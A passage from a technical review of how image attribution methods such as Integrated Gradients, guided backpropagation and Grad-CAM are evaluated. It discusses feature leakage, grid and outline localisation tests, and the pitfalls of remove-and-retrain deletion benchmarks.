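In Shah and colleagues' smallest example, an image is ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, the other nine are 0, and the class is the sign of the non-zero number. The theorem guarantees only that a leaking classifier exists, so they also trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on this data. It classified every image correctly, but its gradient gave equal weight to all of the first five positions. After adversarial training, the gradient of the same kind of network highlighted only the position of the non-zero number.

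The classifier in the proof is simple enough to analyse by hand. If S is the sum of the first five numbers, its output is, apart from a constant factor,

F = ReLU(1 + S) − ReLU(1 − S)

Between S = −1 and S = 1 this equals 2S, so the derivative is 2 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the rest. (The images lie exactly at the ends of this range, where software may return 1 instead of 2, but the five values are still equal.) The gradient describes the function correctly, because changing any of the five numbers would change the output. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this result is natural in hindsight, but warn that people read a map as showing which parts of the particular image mattered.

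IG with a zero baseline avoids the error. If the second number is 1 and the others are 0, the derivative is 2 all along the path, and IG multiplies it by the change in each number. The second number gets 2 × (1 − 0) = 2, and the four empty places get 2 × (0 − 0) = 0, but only because they equal the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5 everywhere, the second number gets 0.5 and each empty place gets −0.5, so all five attributions have the same magnitude, as they do with the gradient.

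GBP has no such factor. The output sends +1 to the first hidden unit and −1 to the second. GBP blocks the −1 and passes the +1 down to all five numbers, so it credits them equally.

Once the uninformative places have content, as the square in BlockMNIST does, the zero baseline no longer protects IG:

| First five numbers | Output F | IG credits | GBP credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
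| 0, 1, 0.3, −0.3, 0 | 2 | 0, 2, 0.6, −0.6, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 1, −0.3, 0, 0 | 1.4 | 0, 2, −0.6, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

When the extra content is 0.3 and −0.3, blanking both numbers leaves the output at 2, just as blanking the square left the predictions unchanged. IG still gives them credits of 0.6 and −0.6. These add up to zero, which matches their joint effect, but a map of absolute values would highlight a region that had no effect as a whole. When only the −0.3 is present, it lowers the output, so IG is right to credit it even though, like a suppressor variable, it carries no information about the class.

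One could therefore check BlockMNIST by adding up IG's signed credits over the null block, which would show whether they mostly cancel or whether the square moved the logit. Shah and colleagues judged the maps by the pixels highlighted, so their result for IG could reflect either case.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

BlockMNIST has no useful context, because the square never helps to identify the digit. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, controlled how useful the context was. They pasted ten kinds of cut-out object, such as dogs and backpacks, onto photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images for each pair. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, then removed one part of the picture at a time to check which parts each network relied on.

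| Test images | Accuracy of object classifier | Accuracy of scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The test assumes that the object matters more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier, so a good map should give the object more credit for the object classifier. Yang and Kim measured the difference in the object's average credit between the two classifiers. Grad-CAM showed a larger difference than any other map-producing method they tested, including IG and GBP.

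In a graded version of the experiment, which bears more directly on the claim, Yang and Kim trained ten scene classifiers, each on a different training set. In the first set, a dog appeared in every bamboo forest and in no other scene, so it was an excellent clue to the class without being part of the forest. In the second set it appeared in two kinds of scene, and so on until it appeared in all ten. The first classifier recognised 97% of bamboo forests with the dog and 78% without it. The classifier trained with dogs in all ten kinds of scene recognised 95% with the dog and 93% without it.

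A method that favoured features belonging to the class itself would give the dog too little credit when it was a useful clue. GBP showed the edges of the dog in every case, and its maps hardly changed across the ten classifiers. IG's credit on the dog also changed much less than Grad-CAM's. Neither method ignored the context, but neither followed its importance well. Clark and colleagues found something similar with watermarks, which received credit whether or not they had been a clue in training.

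Yang and Kim also pasted a dog into a scene and adjusted its pixels until the logits for all the classes were almost the same as without the dog. In one example, the change in the logits had a length of 0.2, compared with 31.9 for the logits themselves. The altered dog was still easy to recognise. In over 80% of the images, most methods, including IG and GBP, gave that region much more credit when the dog was present. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did better. Yang and Kim suspect that IG fails because it multiplies by the input.

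This is strong evidence that an IG map can mislead a viewer, but weaker evidence that IG assigns credit incorrectly. Yang and Kim discarded all negative credits and rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1. The model's output is nearly the same with and without the dog, so by completeness IG's credits must have nearly the same total. Any positive credit that the dog adds must be offset by lower credit elsewhere or by negative credit, which the scoring ignores. This defence doesn't apply to GBP, which doesn't satisfy completeness.

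Accuracy also doesn't fully show what a network uses. If the object and the background each identify the class, a network could rely on either or both, and high accuracy on one alone doesn't show which. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modify datasets to create a known right answer. *XAI-Units* (2025) describes a stricter approach of constructing the network as well as the data, so that the network's behaviour is known in advance. The small tiger and lion network is another example. However, constructed networks may behave quite differently from large trained ones.

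### Several classes in one picture

Grid tests use ordinary trained networks and real photographs. For the grid pointing game, Rao placed four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid, choosing only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. A map explains the logit of one of the four classes, and its score is the share of its positive credit that lies in that class's cell. A map that spread its credit evenly would score 0.25, and a perfect map would score 1.

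On VGG-11 and ResNet-18, IG, GBP and the plain gradient all did poorly at the pixel level. Positive credit was almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. If the credit does belong in that cell, this result contradicts the claim that IG and GBP favour class-specific features.

GBP's result is what we would expect from its class insensitivity. If a method makes the same map for all four classes, its four scores are shares of that one map and add up to 1, so they average exactly 0.25. IG's result has a different explanation, because its maps change with the class.

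The small network shows how an accurate IG map can lose marks. Take a grid of two cells, one with a tiger (stripes and fur) and one with a lion (fur and mane), and let the tiger logit be the average over both cells. Leaving out the common factor of one half, the credits for the tiger logit are:

| Method | Tiger's cell: stripes, fur, mane | Lion's cell: stripes, fur, mane | Positive credit in tiger's cell |
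|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2, 1, −1 | 2, 1, −1 | 50% |
| GBP | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 50% |
| IG | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 75% |

The plain gradient and GBP assign credit to stripes in the lion's cell, where there are none, which is another case of feature leakage. IG avoids this because the missing stripes equal the zero baseline. It still loses a quarter of its score for crediting the lion's fur, although that fur raises the tiger logit. If IG explains the tiger logit minus the lion logit instead, the fur gets no credit, the lion's mane gets negative credit, and the score rises to 100%. Maps therefore score higher on the grid test if they leave out shared features, even when the output being explained depends on them.

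Rao gives a real case of this problem. One grid contained two breeds of dog in opposite corners, and occlusion credited both dogs for the first breed's logit. Covering the second dog had changed that logit, so the attribution was accurate even though it looked like a mistake.

Rao removed this ambiguity with a second test, DiFull. Each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification layer, so nothing in one cell can affect the class score of another. Any credit outside the correct cell must therefore be wrong. IG and GBP both scored almost perfectly. Grad-CAM did worse than on the ordinary grid because the bottom-right photograph in this test shows the same class as the top-left one, and Grad-CAM credited both.

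DiFull is an easy test for IG and GBP because both methods pass signals back along the network's connections and assign exactly zero where there is no connection. Passing rules out the gross error of crediting cells that aren't connected to the output, but GBP would pass even if its map within the correct cell had nothing to do with the class. As Rao acknowledges, the test can't show how well a method divides credit inside that cell, where the stripes, fur and grass would all be.

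The most informative result for IG came from blurring its maps. Rao averaged neighbouring signed credits with a smooth window up to 257 pixels wide, on grids 448 pixels across. On VGG-11, blurred IG at the pixel level scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, and blurring also helped IG on ResNet-18. Averaging lets positive and negative credits cancel, as 0.6 and −0.6 did in the ten-number example. In the two-cell grid, the credits on the lion's fur and mane add up to zero, so averaging over whole cells would leave positive credit only on the tiger. IG's credits therefore contain a good deal of information about where the class is, but in an unblurred map that information is mixed with large credits of opposite sign.

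*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the tests to seven networks and found the same pattern. IG's scores rose steadily as it was applied to deeper layers, and at the last layer it did about as well as Grad-CAM. On VGG-19, blurring raised the rank correlation between pixel-level IG's scores and Grad-CAM's from 0.3 to 0.78, so the two methods tended to succeed and fail on the same pictures.

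One method, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that uses the z⁺ rule in most of its convolutional layers, did well even at the pixel level without blurring. Rao and colleagues suggest that it benefits because it favours positive contributions and the score counts only positive credit. Like the hybrid that Sixt and colleagues examined, such a method can brighten the tiger's cell without separating stripes from fur, so a high grid score does not guarantee class-specific detail.

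Grid scores remain a common way to rank methods. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) compares methods, including IG and GBP, on 500 3-by-3 grids of photographs, where an even spread of credit would score 0.11. *How to Probe* (2025) also compares both methods, applying the grid test to class logits. A researcher who chose a method by these scores would tend to pick one that gives less credit to shared features.

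### Maps scored against an outline

Many localisation tests use a single ordinary photograph and a hand-drawn outline of the object, on the assumption that the evidence lies inside the outline. Suppose 60% of a classifier's tiger score comes from the animal and 40% from the grass. An accurate map would put 60% of its credit inside the outline, but a map that wrongly ignored the grass would score 100%. Such tests therefore reward the bias that the claim attributes to IG and GBP.

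*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) used outlines to test IG and four other methods, but not GBP. The tests covered 11 networks with between 6.9 million and 303 million weights, and three datasets: chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and photographs of cats and dogs. For an outline containing K pixels, the score was the fraction of the K highest-credit pixels that lay inside it. A random map would score, on average, the fraction of the image that the outline covers.

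| Dataset | Average share of image inside outline | IG's top pixels inside outline, range over 11 networks |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 18.1% | 20.1–23.5% |
| Cats and dogs | 29.7% | 32.8–35.8% |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 1.4% | 1.8–3.2% |

IG did only slightly better than chance. A second score averaged the share of positive credit inside the outline and the share of negative credit outside it, so random credit would score 0.5. IG scored between 0.495 and 0.504 for every network and dataset.

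Larger networks did not fix this. Cedro and Chlebus made 90 comparisons between networks of different sizes within a family, covering all five methods and both scores. The largest network was significantly better in 11 of them. In another 31, the difference was significant, but a smaller network did at least as well as the largest. There was no significant difference in the other 48. Most of the differences were small.

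These figures don't support the idea that IG concentrates on the object or the diseased area, but they don't show that IG is inaccurate either. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the pneumothorax classifiers may have relied on imaging artefacts or other cues outside the outline, in which case an accurate map should score badly. They also note that useful medical context can lie outside the marked area. Pixel noise may also have lowered the scores, because they didn't blur the IG maps before scoring them, and blurring had made a large difference in the grid tests.

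A map's resolution can also affect its score. In the pointing game, a method scores a hit if its highest-rated pixel lies inside the outline. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that a map made of uniform patches can have hundreds or thousands of pixels tied for the highest value, and a common version of the test counts a hit if any of them is inside. When one of the tied pixels was picked at random instead, LIME and KernelSHAP, which work with patches, lost most of their advantage. Averaging every map over 16-by-16-pixel cells brought the leading methods' scores closer together. Comparisons between fine-grained maps such as IG's and coarse ones such as Grad-CAM's therefore partly measure patch size.

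## Deleting the top-ranked pixels

Researchers can also test a map on ordinary photographs by deleting the pixels it ranks highest and measuring how well a network performs without them. If the map has found what the network relies on, performance should drop sharply. IG and GBP do badly on the best-known test of this kind. The claim about class-specific features suggests one possible explanation, that the deletions may leave enough indirect evidence for a network to classify the photographs.

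### Deletion without retraining

The simplest deletion test uses the trained network unchanged. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) compares 14 methods on eight datasets. Its version of the test replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a neutral value, records the class logit, and repeats with more pixels each time. The score is the average logit over all the steps, so a low score is better for the map. If the lowest-ranked pixels are replaced first, a high score is better.

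No replacement value for a deleted pixel is fully neutral. Using the dataset's average colour barely changes pixels that were already close to it, much as IG with a black baseline gives no credit to black pixels. Random colours add sharp specks, and a local blur can leave much of the information in place.

The more serious flaw is that deletion fills the image with grey specks, while the network was trained on clean photographs. A ResNet-50 classifies 76.68% of clean ImageNet test images correctly. After random deletion of 90% of the pixels, its accuracy drops to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reaches 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and the original network failed because the images were unlike those it was trained on. A fall in the logit after deleting the top-ranked pixels could have the same cause.

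Gevaert and colleagues delete at most 15% of the pixels to limit this effect, but even that can be too many. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reports that deleting the 10% of pixels ranked highest by one smoothed method cut a trained network's accuracy from 84.5% to 44% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. A retrained network still reached 75% with the same pixels deleted.

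### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed retraining as the remedy in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, and published an extended version in 2019. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), starts with a trained network and a map that ranks the pixels of each training and test image. The researchers replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network is trained on images with replaced pixels, it can learn to ignore them. Low accuracy means that the removed pixels held information the new network could not get from the rest of the image.

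They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information about the class. One ranking they tried was the worst possible, with the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted useless inputs, so a completely wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held up until the deletions reached the four informative inputs.

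The main experiment used ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species). Hooker and colleagues compared 18 estimators, counting variants and controls, at five levels of deletion, and averaged five training runs for each result. One control ranked the pixels at random. Another was a Sobel filter, an edge detector that never consults the network. The ImageNet accuracies after retraining, in per cent, were:

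| Pixels deleted | Random | Edge detector | Plain gradient | IG | GBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.65 | 72.89 | 72.94 | 73.17 | 72.29 |
| 30% | 71.02 | 71.94 | 72.22 | 72.72 | 71.91 |
| 50% | 69.13 | 71.61 | 70.97 | 72.03 | 71.18 |
| 70% | 67.06 | 70.56 | 70.72 | 71.68 | 71.48 |
| 90% | 63.53 | 65.94 | 66.75 | 68.20 | 70.38 |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient, IG and GBP do worse than random deletion at every level. Their figures support this except for GBP at 10% deletion, which did slightly better than random on all three datasets.

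Two kinds of variant, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared makes maps for several noisy copies of an image, squares the maps and averages them. VarGrad takes the variance of the maps instead. With 90% of the pixels deleted, SmoothGrad-Squared brought ImageNet accuracy down to 11.09% when applied to the plain gradient, 29.41% when applied to IG and 15.53% when applied to GBP. Averaging the maps without squaring them did not give this improvement.

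### Do the methods leave indirect evidence behind?

Two findings support the idea that deleting the pixels IG and GBP rank highest removes only narrow, class-specific evidence. The first is that photographs are redundant. In the 2018 experiments, 99% of the pixels in ImageNet images were deleted at random, and a new network still classified 45.40% of the images correctly among 1,000 classes. If a tiger's stripes were deleted, a new network could still learn from its legs, its fur and the grass around it.

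Second, the variants that did well tended to remove whole objects. If their maps cover the whole tiger and the unsuccessful ones don't, the unsuccessful ones may be too narrow.

The rest of the table fits this reading poorly. The edge detector did worse than random deletion at every level on ImageNet, and it can't favour class-specific features because it uses no class information. IG and GBP could have failed for the same reason as the edge detector.

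The pattern across deletion levels doesn't fit this explanation either. If the direct evidence is in the top-ranked 10% of pixels, deleting them should remove most of the stripes, while random deletion would leave nine-tenths of them. Yet at this level IG did 0.5 percentage points worse than random, and GBP did only 0.36 points better. Redundancy could hide an early loss, but it doesn't explain why IG's deficit grows to 4.7 points at 90% deletion, when only the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels remains. GBP's deficit at that level is 6.9 points. A method that overlooked indirect evidence would give those pixels scores close to zero, and there is no obvious reason why they should rank at the very bottom.

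ROAR also can't tell whether a map leaves out informative pixels because the attribution method missed them or because the network didn't use them. A reviewer of the 2019 version, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, asked what would happen to an accurate map of a network that had learned to use only a decoy in the corner of each image. ROAR would delete the decoy, the new network would learn from the main object, and the map would get a lower score. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison for this reason. They argue that it measures which pixels are informative in the data, whereas attribution methods are meant to show which pixels a particular network used.

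Hooker and colleagues accept a version of this objection for decision stumps, simple classifiers that use one feature and ignore an equally good substitute. For such a classifier, a random ranking can appear to beat the best possible one unless the researchers recompute the map after each round of retraining. They consider ROAR valid for deep networks, where every feature can contribute to the prediction. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues are less confident, because nothing in training guarantees that a network will use every informative feature in proportion to how informative it is. The objection seems hard to dismiss for ImageNet networks, which have many redundant cues available.

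### Useful pixels at both ends of the ranking

Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keep and retrain, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the others. Combining the two tests gives a direct comparison. Keeping 10% leaves the top tenth of the ranking, and removing 90% leaves the bottom tenth, so both networks have the same number of pixels to learn from. On ImageNet the accuracies, in per cent, were:

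| Pixels left | Random | Plain gradient | IG | GBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked 10% | 63.60 | 67.63 | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| Lowest-ranked 10% | 63.53 | 66.75 | 68.20 | 70.38 |

The top and bottom tenths of each ranking are both more useful than a random tenth of the image, and nearly as useful as each other. For GBP, their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point. The pattern is stronger on Birdsnap, where accuracy is 62.59% with the top tenth of GBP's ranking, 59.76% with the bottom tenth, and about 38% with random pixels. Deleting more pixels can even raise accuracy, which rose on Birdsnap from 55.47% with the top half of GBP's ranking deleted to 59.76% with the top nine-tenths deleted.

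The signs of the scores could explain this simply. ROAR's basic ranking orders pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, so a pixel with a strongly negative score is among the last to be deleted, after thousands of pixels with scores near zero. In IG, such a pixel is strong evidence against the class. In GBP, negative scores come from the first layer's edge filters, so the lowest-ranked pixels may lie along the same contours as the highest-ranked ones.

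Squaring the scores before ranking puts the pixels with weak scores last instead, and this alone made all three methods slightly better than random. In the 2018 experiments, with 90% of the pixels deleted, squaring lowered accuracy from 67.76% to 62.31% for the plain gradient and from 70.40% to about 62% for GBP, compared with 63.71% for random deletion. The signs of the scores can therefore explain the worse-than-random results, but not the success of SmoothGrad-Squared, which lowered accuracy by about another 50 points for the plain gradient.

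Cai and colleagues analyse how shared features can get negative scores. Suppose a tawny coat adds 1 to the tiger logit and 2 to the lion logit. In a picture where the tiger logit is 3 and the lion logit is 2, the tiger probability is 73%. Without the tawny colour, the logits would be 2 and 0, and the tiger probability would rise to 88%. The colour therefore gets positive credit on a map of the tiger logit but negative on a map of the tiger probability.

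Deletion can then make such a feature more informative. Suppose 60 of 100 tigers and 80 of 100 lions are tawny. Someone who sees only the coat colour does best by guessing "lion" for tawny animals and "tiger" for the others, which is right 60% of the time. ROAR ranks the pixels in each picture by the map for its own class, so it removes the tawny patches from the lion pictures but leaves them in the tiger pictures. A tawny coat now appears only on tigers, and the best guess is right 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues give a general proof that deletion increases the information in such features, although the proof uses an approximation and assumes that the shared feature is more common than the class.

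In the MNIST examples, the pixels with negative IG scores formed a 1 in a picture of a 7 and a 4 in a picture of a 9. A new network trained on the pixels left after deletion would still have plenty of information to learn from.

This explanation partly resembles the claim under test, because a shared feature does survive deletion. But IG gave the tawny coat a large negative score, which is visible in the full map, and the deletion order then ranked it as least important. The explanation also applies less directly to the original ROAR results, because Hooker and colleagues describe explaining the predicted class's logit, for which a tawny coat would have a positive score.

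Cai and colleagues repeated ROAR and keep-and-retrain on three smaller datasets, but did not test GBP. With a tenth of the pixels left on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 83.9% for IG's top tenth, 79.5% for its bottom tenth and 63.3% for random pixels. On STL-10, another set of photographs, accuracy was 72.0% for the top tenth and 60.7% for the bottom tenth, about the same as for random pixels. The negative pixels can therefore be very useful or hardly useful at all, depending on the data and the network.

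They also tried deleting pixels in order of attribution magnitude, retraining only the network's last layer. IG then lowered accuracy much more than random deletion on MNIST (11.4% against 32.9%) and slightly more on STL-10 (13.2% against 15.3%), but slightly less on CIFAR-10 (19.7% against 19.1%). Correcting for signs helps IG, but doesn't make it reliably better than random deletion.

### Disagreement over keep and retrain

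The variants that did best on ROAR did poorly when the researchers kept their top-ranked pixels instead of deleting them. Keeping the top tenth ranked by SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to the plain gradient, gave 63.25% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly less than keeping random pixels. Keeping VarGrad's top tenth gave only 53.38%. GBP did better than either, although it was the worst method in the ROAR table at 90% deletion.

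Hooker and colleagues treat keep and retrain as the easier test and call it "a poor discriminator between estimators". In 2018, the best and worst methods differed by 7.08 points when a tenth of the pixels were kept, compared with 59.6 points under ROAR when nine-tenths were removed. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR's gap is inflated because it compares signed rankings with squared ones, and only the signed rankings have the problem with negative pixels. In their own tests, keep and retrain separated the methods well and ranked IG first on all three datasets.

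That result doesn't hold for every network. Cai and colleagues used a version of the test on ImageNet that needs less computation because only the last layer is retrained. IG did well on a ResNet-50, but on a Swin transformer, which is based on attention instead of convolution, it did almost the same as random in both directions. They suggest the cause may be long flat stretches on IG's path or contributions that cancel. For instance, the function (x1 − x2)² is zero all along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so IG gives both inputs zero credit, although changing either one alone would change the output.

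Keep and retrain does count against one part of the claim. If IG and GBP ranked direct evidence above indirect evidence, the top tenth of pixels should be much more useful than the bottom tenth. On ImageNet, the top tenth was better by only 2.2 points for IG and 0.7 for GBP.

### Scattered pixels and telltale holes

A new network can often predict a missing pixel from its neighbours. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between pixels that share a side and 0.82 between diagonal neighbours. Deleting the top-ranked pixels of a grainy map, such as one from IG, leaves surviving pixels scattered among the holes, whereas deleting those of a smooth map removes a connected region that nearby pixels cannot replace.

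In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) measured how much this matters without using any attribution method. They deleted either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from the bird photographs in the CUB-200 dataset, then retrained.

| Area deleted | Accuracy after deleting random pixels | Accuracy after deleting one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
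| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither kind of deletion uses any information about birds or the network. At 90% deletion, the difference in shape alone accounts for almost 57 points, comparable to the gap between the best and worst estimators in ROAR. The successful methods, which remove whole objects, may therefore have found more of the evidence or simply made larger holes.

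Scatter alone can't explain why IG and GBP did worse than random deletion, because random deletion also scatters its holes. Rong and colleagues identified another information leak that could explain it. Suppose a classifier is trained to detect whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. Deleting the pixels that a good map ranks highest removes the object but leaves a hole on the same side, so a new network can infer the answer from the hole's position. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this as exploiting a spurious correlation between the mask and the label.

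Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on masks from IG, GBP and their variants, without any pixel values, to see how much the holes reveal. On CIFAR-10 it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a smoothed version of IG, against about 85% for a network that saw complete images. Random masks don't outline the object, so this leak penalises any method that does, including an edge detector.

They then filled each hole with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which made the masks much harder to detect. With plain grey filling, the smoothed version of IG had ranked last of four IG variants when the top pixels were removed first, and best when the bottom pixels were removed first. With the new filling, it ranked best in both cases. Across eight methods, the correlation between the rankings from the two removal orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61.

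The new filling also made retraining almost unnecessary, because the methods ranked nearly the same without it. Rong and colleagues call the version without retraining ROAD (remove and debias). In this test, unmodified IG was among the better methods, while unmodified GBP did badly in both orders. Their similar failures in ROAR may therefore have had different causes.

### Blurring a map to improve its score

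If large holes improve a ROAR score, blurring a map should improve it too, and Song and colleagues found that it usually does. They applied either a Gaussian blur or a max-pooling filter, which replaces each value with the largest one nearby, to the finished maps. Neither filter used the image or the network. They tested each filter in 81 comparisons, covering three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of deletion. The maps included IG, mostly in squared form, but not GBP.

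| Test | Blur lowered accuracy | Max-pooling lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

Lower accuracy is better in both tests, so ROAD's more careful filling did not remove the advantage. Grad-CAM benefited less clearly from the filters, presumably because its maps are already coarse. Smoothness predicted the result even among unprocessed maps. Song and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and level of deletion.

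Their theoretical argument is that processing a map without using the network cannot add information about the network. They also construct a case in which the score improves while all such information is lost. An image consists of two random bits, and the class is the first bit. The original map ranks one bit or the other higher, depending on the network, so deleting the higher-ranked bit removes the class information only half the time. If we replace every map with a fixed one that always ranks the first bit higher, deletion removes the class information every time and the ROAR score is perfect, but the map contains no information about the network.

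Blurring can't create information, but it may have improved the results partly by making existing information easier to use, as it did for IG in the grid tests. However, the grid tests blurred signed scores, whereas most of the maps here had already lost their signs. The rectangle experiment also shows that large holes lower accuracy even when their position is random.

Researchers still rely on these scores. Sarpong and Commey count ROAR and keep-and-retrain among the more defensible tests because both tests control for the unfamiliar look of altered images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* cites a ROAR result on CIFAR-10, where deleting the half of the pixels ranked highest by its variant of IG reduced accuracy to about 30%, far lower than with the other methods. That may reflect better attribution, but showing this would require comparing maps of equal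 smoothness. In 2019, a NeurIPS reviewer had already asked for a step that would give every method the same coarseness.

### Comparing the top directly with the bottom

Shah and colleagues compare the two ends of a pixel ranking with a measure called DiffROAR. They train one network on images that keep only the top k% of pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom k%. DiffROAR is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. A positive value means the highly ranked pixels are more useful, and a random ranking should score zero on average.

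The experiments tested only plain gradients, not IG or GBP, and ranked pixels by gradient magnitude. Simple networks without convolutions scored above zero on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, but often no better than random on Fashion MNIST. Standard ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet had negative scores whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest.

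Adversarially trained ResNets had positive scores on the same datasets, and stronger adversarial training raised the scores further. Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to feature leakage, which they demonstrated with BlockMNIST.

The negative scores count against the idea that plain gradients select narrow but highly class-specific evidence, since such evidence should make the top-ranked pixels more useful than the bottom-ranked ones. The signs of the gradients can't explain the scores, because the ranking ignored them, but the shape of the masks still could. If the largest gradients cluster on the object and the smallest are spread over the picture, the bottom-ranked pixels give the new network a sparse view of the whole scene. Shah and colleagues also deleted colour channels separately, so a pixel could lose its red value and keep its green and blue, which would make the missing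 value easier to guess.

### An experiment that could identify the cause

ROAR does not show why IG and GBP fail, because narrow evidence, negative scores, deleted pixels that are easy to fill in, and masks that reveal the class can all keep the new network's accuracy high. Narrow evidence is the least supported of these explanations, because no one has shown that the evidence left behind is indirect.

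A decisive experiment would start with pictures assembled from known parts. Each animal could have a marking that belongs to its class, a coat that it shares with one other class, and a background that matches the class in, say, 80% of the pictures. Before making any maps, the researchers would replace one part at a time to measure how much the trained network's output depended on each. They could then compute an ideal ranking from those measurements and test it in the same way as the IG and GBP rankings.

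The next step would be to rule out the other explanations. Averaging every map over cells of equal size would make all the methods equally coarse, and ranking by magnitude as well as by signed score would show the effect of the signs. For a fair control, the researchers could apply each mask to a different picture, so that the holes had the same shapes but were not chosen from that picture's own map. They could also fill the holes from neighbouring pixels and train a separate network on the masks alone to check that the holes no longer revealed the class.

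They would then have to find out what the new network had learned. If its accuracy collapsed when they swapped the backgrounds of the altered test pictures, it would be relying on context. Swapping the coats would test for reliance on shared features in the same way. The claim would gain support if IG or GBP removed the markings more thoroughly than the ideal ranking did, and the new network relied on coats and backgrounds more than the original had. If the new network still recognised the animals from remnants of their markings, the methods would have failed to remove even the direct evidence.

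## Changing the explained output or the training

Deletion tests alter the image but not the map. Several groups have instead tried to make the maps more class-specific, either by comparing maps across classes or by training the network differently. A method that already favoured class-specific features would gain little from this, so a large gain indicates that its ordinary maps lacked class-specificity.

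### Subtracting the other classes

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) started from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), using the z⁺ rule in most layers. For pictures with both a zebra and an elephant, LRP produced the same map for either class. Pixels on strong edges got high credit whatever the class, and the zebra's pixels stood out only because they got more credit for "zebra" than for other classes.

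Gu and colleagues therefore make a second map for an invented opposite class, "non-zebra". One version spreads the zebra score evenly over all the other classes and passes it back from there. Another reverses the signs of the last-layer weights that feed the zebra logit. They subtract the non-zebra map from the zebra map and set negative values to zero. LRP preserves the total credit, so the two maps have equal totals and need no rescaling. The resulting map marked only zebras, even in a picture of mixed herds.

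They also found the highest-ranked point of each map on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, replaced a 9 by 9 patch there with average values, and measured the fall in the correct class's activation:

| Map | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Plain gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| GBP | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, even spread | 0.209 | 0.384 |
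| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

GBP did best on VGG-16, although its maps there hardly depend on the class. When a picture has one main object, marking the object's most striking part is usually enough to do well. A test with one class per picture could not show that GBP would have marked the same spot for another class.

Spreading the score evenly gives a lorry as much say in "non-zebra" as a horse. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps for similar classes still look similar. Wang and Wang (2022) instead weight each rival class by how strongly the network favours it. If φ_t is the map for the target class t and y_s the logit of class s, their weighted contrast is

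φ_t − Σ_{s≠t} α_s φ_s, where α_s = e^{y_s} / Σ_{k≠t} e^{y_k}

For the plain gradient, this is the gradient of the softmax probability p, apart from a factor of p(1 − p) that is the same for every pixel. Starting the backward pass at the probability instead of the logit therefore gives the same pattern.

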